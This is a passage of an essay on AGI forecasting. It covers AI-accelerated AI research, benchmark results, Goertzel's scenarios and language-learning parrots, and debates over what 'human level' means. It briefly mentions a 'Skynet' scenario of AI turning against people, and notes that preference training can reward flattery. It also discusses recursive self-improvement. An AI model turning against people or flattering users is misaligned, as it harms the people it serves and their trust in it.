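Capability depends on both training computation and the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers speed up only the second. So to double the overall pace, they have to make efficiency grow perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding efficient algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in efficiency, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve.

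Her last step is the practical version of the shrinking gains in the table. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at double the old pace. The METR result therefore shows that the first links of something like Goertzel's chain exist, but not which row of the table they belong to. METR's team looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against the last row, at least in the short term.

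Tadepalli disputes the 80%. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and he calculates that accounting for this brings AI's own share of the acceleration below half. This matters for Kurzweil's feedback because software can improve software as fast as the experiments run, but if much of the acceleration comes from buying chips, it also depends on factories, power stations and investors.

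### Choosing the next experiment

A chain of self-improvement needs machines that are good at deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight AI research problems, the model under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Twenty-four human experts did the same job with the same coding model. For each problem, the researchers compared how much computing time the tested model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score.

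Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert's, so Goertzel was right that artificial researchers would be cheap. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that.

That looks like the start of an explosion, but another measure from the same tests shows no acceleration. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing time they used, has doubled about every fifteen months throughout. The models are reaching good results much faster, but their best results are improving at the same rate as before.

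Jaffe and Sherburn also checked how original the work was. They had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI systems submitted. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions. Most of the better AI solutions combined known methods. A more worrying result for the prospect of rapid self-improvement came when the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems. The efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The scoring method had not been hidden from the experts, and four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. But real research seldom comes with a scoring method, and an AI that tries to build a better mind will have to choose its own measure of improvement.

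Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model. This raised, from 51% to 88%, the model's probability that improving research judgement alone would be enough to make progress self-reinforcing. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, since it assumes that judgement improves as fast in large-scale research as on small problems with quick feedback.

### How long the feedback might last

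Forecasters who know this evidence still disagree. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate chaired by Patel (2026), he discusses a "software-only singularity", in which the supply of chips stays fixed and better AIs keep finding ways to get more out of it. The feedback would have to continue through many factors of ten before it stopped, and Erdil doesn't think the present evidence justifies much confidence that it would. He gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project,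 a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%.

Erdil's doubt is close to McDermott's point about shrinking gains, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out either. A year of faster progress at one company can't show whether the gains will shrink over the next ten generations of models. But even Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, five years before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

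## Goertzel's other route, the problem of language, and what "human level" means

Erdil and Kokotajlo attach probabilities to one particular future, and Kurzweil attaches dates to one. Goertzel thought AGI was too uncertain for a single forecast to be very useful. He preferred scenario analysis, in which planners describe several very different futures in detail and consider all of them. According to Proulx, Goertzel imagined AI researchers, technology commentators, and social and business leaders filling in the scenarios together.

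### Kurzweil's future as one of several

Goertzel's scenarios fall into three groups. In the first, AI makes steady incremental progress without any sudden change. In the second, a dead end, researchers go on producing useful narrow AI but never reach AGI. In the third, an AGI-based Singularity, somebody builds an AGI and it transforms the world.

He then divides the Singularity group by how things turn out for people. In "Skynet", named after the computer system in the *Terminator* films, the AI turns against people. In "Sysop", one AI looks after the basic workings of the world, as a system operator looks after a computer network. In "coherent extrapolated volition", an idea of Yudkowsky's, an AI works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and acts on that. Kurzweil's future, in which people merge with their machines, is another of these outcomes.

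This limits how much McDermott's objections can lower the probability of a Singularity. If a reader gives some kind of Singularity a 30% chance and assigns a third of that to Kurzweil's version, a complete refutation of his version would remove only ten percentage points, leaving 20 for the other versions.

However, listing scenarios doesn't show how likely each one is, so it can't supply the confidence intervals that Goertzel wanted from Kurzweil. A detailed story also tends to seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail is another thing that could be false.

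### A million parrots

Goertzel's own favourite route to AGI began with talking parrots. He imagined millions of them living in online virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people move around and chat through figures called avatars. Each parrot would have its own memories, habits and tastes, but all would share a store of knowledge, including everything they had learned about English.

The parrots would start with simple English and a learning program. Suppose a parrot tells someone that the ball is behind the tree, and the person walks behind the tree and picks it up. The parrot receives a reward for being understood, which strengthens the rules that produced the sentence. The lesson goes into the common store, so parrots elsewhere in the virtual world can use it too. If the person looks confused instead, that is a reason for the program to try a different wording. As their English improved,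 the parrots would become more fun to talk to, so people would talk to them more and their English would improve further.

Goertzel wanted the program to have some kind of body so that it could connect words to things it could see and do. A virtual body is also much cheaper than a robot. After the parrots, the avatars would be shaped like people, perhaps babies at first, and would explore their world and ask about it. They would lack the biases that help human infants learn, but Proulx notes Goertzel's point that each could have thousands of teachers to compensate.

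Goertzel's company, Novamente, had begun on the easiest part. Ward's BBC report from September 2007, *Online worlds to be AI incubators*, describes Novamente software that learned by controlling avatars. The company planned to start with pets that would become cleverer as their owners trained them, and to try parrots and babies later. The blog Ugotrade reported that Novamente had partnered with the Electric Sheep Company and that the two would show their plans at a trade conference in San Jose that October.

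Goertzel expected this approach to beat human-brain emulation because it didn't require a brain scanner. It needed ordinary computers, a good learning program and many users, and virtual worlds already had the users. J. Storrs Hall also expected a shortcut. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (The Futurist, 2006), he called Kurzweil too conservative on this point and predicted that AI would arrive well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. Hall was less happy about the prospect, because an AI developed this way might lack the human values that one patterned on human brains might have built in. Goertzel hoped that AGIs raised in constant contact with people would become part of human society as they grew more intelligent.

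Goertzel granted that progress towards emulation is easier to graph. A forecaster can plot scanner resolution and chip speed, extend both lines and read off a year. Nobody could do the same for a parrot's progress towards general intelligence, because it depended on a learning method that didn't exist yet. This made Kurzweil's route easier to argue for in a book, but it wasn't evidence that the route would be quicker.

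### How language models learned instead

Goertzel was right that a program not copied from a brain would get there first, at least for fluent language. But language models learned mostly from text. In pretraining, a program is given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the one that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across much of what people have put online.

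A rough calculation, with invented figures for the parrots, shows why stored text had the advantage. Suppose 50,000 people are talking to parrots at all times, each typing ten words a minute. The parrots would receive 720 million words a day, or about 260 billion a year. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which is roughly 11 trillion words. The parrots would need over forty years to collect that many.

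Children learn language from far less, perhaps a hundred million words by their early teens. So a program as efficient as a child could have learned from a few hours of parrot talk. Goertzel was in effect betting that interaction and a body would make learning much more efficient. The companies that built language models didn't need that efficiency, because they had enough text to train models that learned inefficiently.

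Human feedback came afterwards. Developers show people two answers to the same question, A and B, and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a second program, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r so that

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the same S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for test scores. If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

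This is fairly close to the parrots' reward, except that a language model earns it when somebody likes its answer rather than when somebody understands it, and people sometimes like flattery. Goertzel expected conversation with a crowd of users to teach the language, but the users arrived after the models could already talk, and their feedback mainly shaped how the models behaved.

Other parts of his picture resemble today's chatbots. Everyone who uses a chatbot shares one trained network, and many chatbots also keep separate notes on each user, much as the parrots had a common store and private memories. He underestimated how far a program could get without a body. Some researchers still argue that words mean little to a program that has never handled the things they refer to, but language models have become useful anyway.

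### Goertzel's later work and forecasts

Goertzel still pursues a route to AGI other than language models. As of 2026 he runs SingularityNET, which he founded to distribute AI over blockchains, and he remains a leading developer of OpenCog, a framework for building AGI. His designs store knowledge as a network of nodes and links, each with a probability that it is true and a number for how much attention it deserves. The program draws inferences across the network and evolves new procedures by trial and selection. OpenCog's newest version, Hyperon, is meant to work alongside neural networks.

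In 2023 Goertzel guessed that systems like ChatGPT, though not ChatGPT itself, could probably replace about 80% of the jobs people do within a few years, without any AGI. Early in 2024 he called human-level AGI plausible within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is near the middle of that range. In Goertzel's view, then, a machine could do most paid work and still lack general intelligence, which raises the question of what "human-level" should measure.

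### McDermott on language

McDermott took up that question in "Level-headed", a four-page essay in the same issue as Goertzel's reply. He was almost certainly its only author. dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 171* (2007), a listing of the journal's contents, lists him alone, and the abstract uses "I" throughout. One index credits the essay to Charniak and McDermott (2007), perhaps because Eugene Charniak, a specialist in language processing, had written an AI textbook with McDermott in 1985.

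"Level-headed" appears on pages 1183 to 1186, ten pages after Goertzel's essay ends. It seems to belong with the issue's essays by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and by McCarthy on what AI would need to succeed. Its abstract doesn't mention Goertzel or Kurzweil, so it probably isn't McDermott's reply to Goertzel.

McDermott argues that human-level intelligence is not a well-defined goal. He expects the milestones to keep moving unpredictably as researchers learn more about thinking, and past achievements to rise or fall in esteem as they do. He would enjoy a computer that solved brain teasers as well as the average scientist, but he calls it parochial to concentrate on such things because that ignores language, which plays a part in everything people do and which researchers hardly understood in computational terms. He was optimistic that they would work it out eventually, "but not without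 new ideas".

He was right about the importance of language, perhaps more than he expected. He saw it as a problem neglected in favor of more fashionable brain teasers. The programs that learned language later became the ones that solve those brain teasers.

It is less clear whether new ideas were needed. Neural networks and next-word prediction were both old ideas by 2007. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was new in 2017. It lets a program weigh every earlier word in a passage when it predicts the next one, and it runs efficiently on large numbers of chips. The transformer was therefore at least one new idea, but it concerned how to build and train networks and explains very little about how language works. McDermott was presumably hoping for an idea that would explain how language works, and linguists still don't have one.

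### What counts as human level

Chess is the standard example of a milestone that seemed less significant once a machine reached it. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a history of the field which says that young researchers in the 1950s and 1960s believed finding the essence of great chess playing would mean reaching the core of human thought. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and hardly anyone concluded that it could think. Something similar is happening to the Turing test, which Kurzweil chose as his criterion. People now disagree about whether language models have passed it, and many who think they have deny that passing shows intelligence.

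The results of late 2026 are hard to describe with a single "human level". The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the prime numbers since 1859. In the same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a test where the player must work out the rules of small, unfamiliar worlds, using a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. People could solve every world in the test when it came out in March.

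The proof and the test scores come from different companies' models, so together they don't describe a single system. The two Astra scores are from the same model, but they differ by thirty points depending on the equipment used with it, so it isn't obvious which score represents the model's level.

"Human level" is hard to define partly because an AI's abilities can be uneven. Suppose an AI is 50 times as good as a typical adult at proving theorems, 5 times as good at answering questions and 0.7 times as good at learning new games (the figures are invented). Its average is far above human level, but it is still worse than a typical adult at learning new games. Kurzweil's "strong AI" has to match people across the range of intellectual tasks, so this AI would not qualify. If all three abilities grow in proportion, the AI will be about 71 times as good as a typical adult at proving theorems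 by the time it matches one at learning new games.

On Kurzweil's definition, then, there may never be a period when machines are roughly as clever as people. They would be much better than people at some things and worse at others until they at least matched people at everything, and by then they would be far better at most things. The date they lose their last weakness could matter much less than the date they become good at, say, AI research.

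Goertzel shared some of McDermott's doubt, even though "human-level" is in the title of his paper. According to Proulx, Goertzel preferred "AGI" because it is hard to say what the human level is, and because there is no reason to think human minds are the cleverest possible. Goertzel defines intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. This definition doesn't mention people, but it leaves a similar problem, because somebody still has to decide which goals and environments count, and how much.

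The philosophy paper *Where lies the grail?* argues that without a reasonably clear conception of human intelligence, "human level" can't name the goal of AI research or provide a standard for judging machines. That seems too strict for forecasting. "Adult" is also vague, yet people can tell that a toddler isn't one. A forecaster can also replace the phrase with something testable, such as an AI that can do any job a person does entirely at a computer, for no more than the person's salary. McDermott's point is a good reason to ask for such a definition, but it doesn't show that Kurzweil's forecast has no content.

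McDermott ends his abstract by asking whether people and machines will understand each other once they can talk. Alpöge's proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No one could read that much, but a 76,000-line version followed five days later, so the answer may depend on how much effort machines put into explaining their work.

### McCarthy and the missing date

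McCarthy's essay *From here to human-level AI* appears between Goertzel's and McDermott's in the same issue. He took much the same view as in his 2002 answer to Kurzweil. He thought the necessary ideas were still missing, so nobody could reliably predict a date, but if he had to bet, he would choose the twenty-first century.

He had reason to be careful. Open Philanthropy repeats Moravec's claim that McCarthy started the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years.

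Unlike McDermott, McCarthy (2004) was willing to say what human level required, and he listed the requirements in a set of lecture slides. Among other things, a human-level program must accept new facts without a programmer redesigning it, revise its own concepts, reason about what would have happened if things had gone differently, and observe its own mental state. These requirements arise from a problem he called the common sense informatic situation, in which there is no limit in advance to what might turn out to be relevant.

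He illustrated this with a puzzle about using a barometer to find the height of a building. The textbook answer is to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom. But one could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A program that knows only the physics of pressure would find only the first solution.

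Near the start of the slides, McCarthy asked whether more of the same, such as computers a thousand times faster or bigger neural nets, would be enough to reach human level, and he answered no. This now looks like his worst prediction, since much bigger neural networks, with some new ideas about how to train them, can handle the barometer puzzle and much else. But he also allowed that a learning system might reach human-level performance without anybody gaining the understanding that his logic-based approach would have provided, which is a fair description of what happened.

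His position on dates was stronger, because in 2007 nobody could have known that the transformer was ten years away.

### The quarrel over publicity

McDermott also thought that Kurzweil's books did harm by adding to the kind of hype that had damaged AI research before. In 1984, when investment in AI companies was growing rapidly, he chaired a conference panel on the danger that inflated expectations would end in a collapse. A few years later the market for specialized AI computers did collapse, and much of the funding disappeared. Promising human-level AI by a fixed year can lead to the same disappointment, and researchers who never made that promise may lose their grants.

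Goertzel accepted that overoptimistic promises had contributed to earlier declines, but he welcomed Kurzweil's books for getting the public excited about AGI. He was more worried that most researchers had retreated to narrow problems, and he wanted general intelligence back in the mainstream. Proulx records his comparison with physics, where people work on unified theories without having to promise results soon. McCarthy similarly doubted that much of the research aimed at short-term payoffs was on any path to human-level AI, and added that the researchers didn't claim it was. Goertzel was also helping to organize AGI as a field. Ugotrade's report announces the first conference on AGI, held in Memphis in March 2008 in cooperation with AAAI.

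Later events partly supported each side. Google researchers designed the transformer for machine translation, a narrow AI task, which counts against McCarthy's and Goertzel's low opinion of such work. But companies that openly wanted AGI were the ones that spent enormous sums to find out how far the design would go. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, one of the earliest of these companies, had once worked for Goertzel and had suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to him. AI has attracted far more hype since 2022 than Kurzweil's books produced, and so far funding has continued, mainly because the products work.
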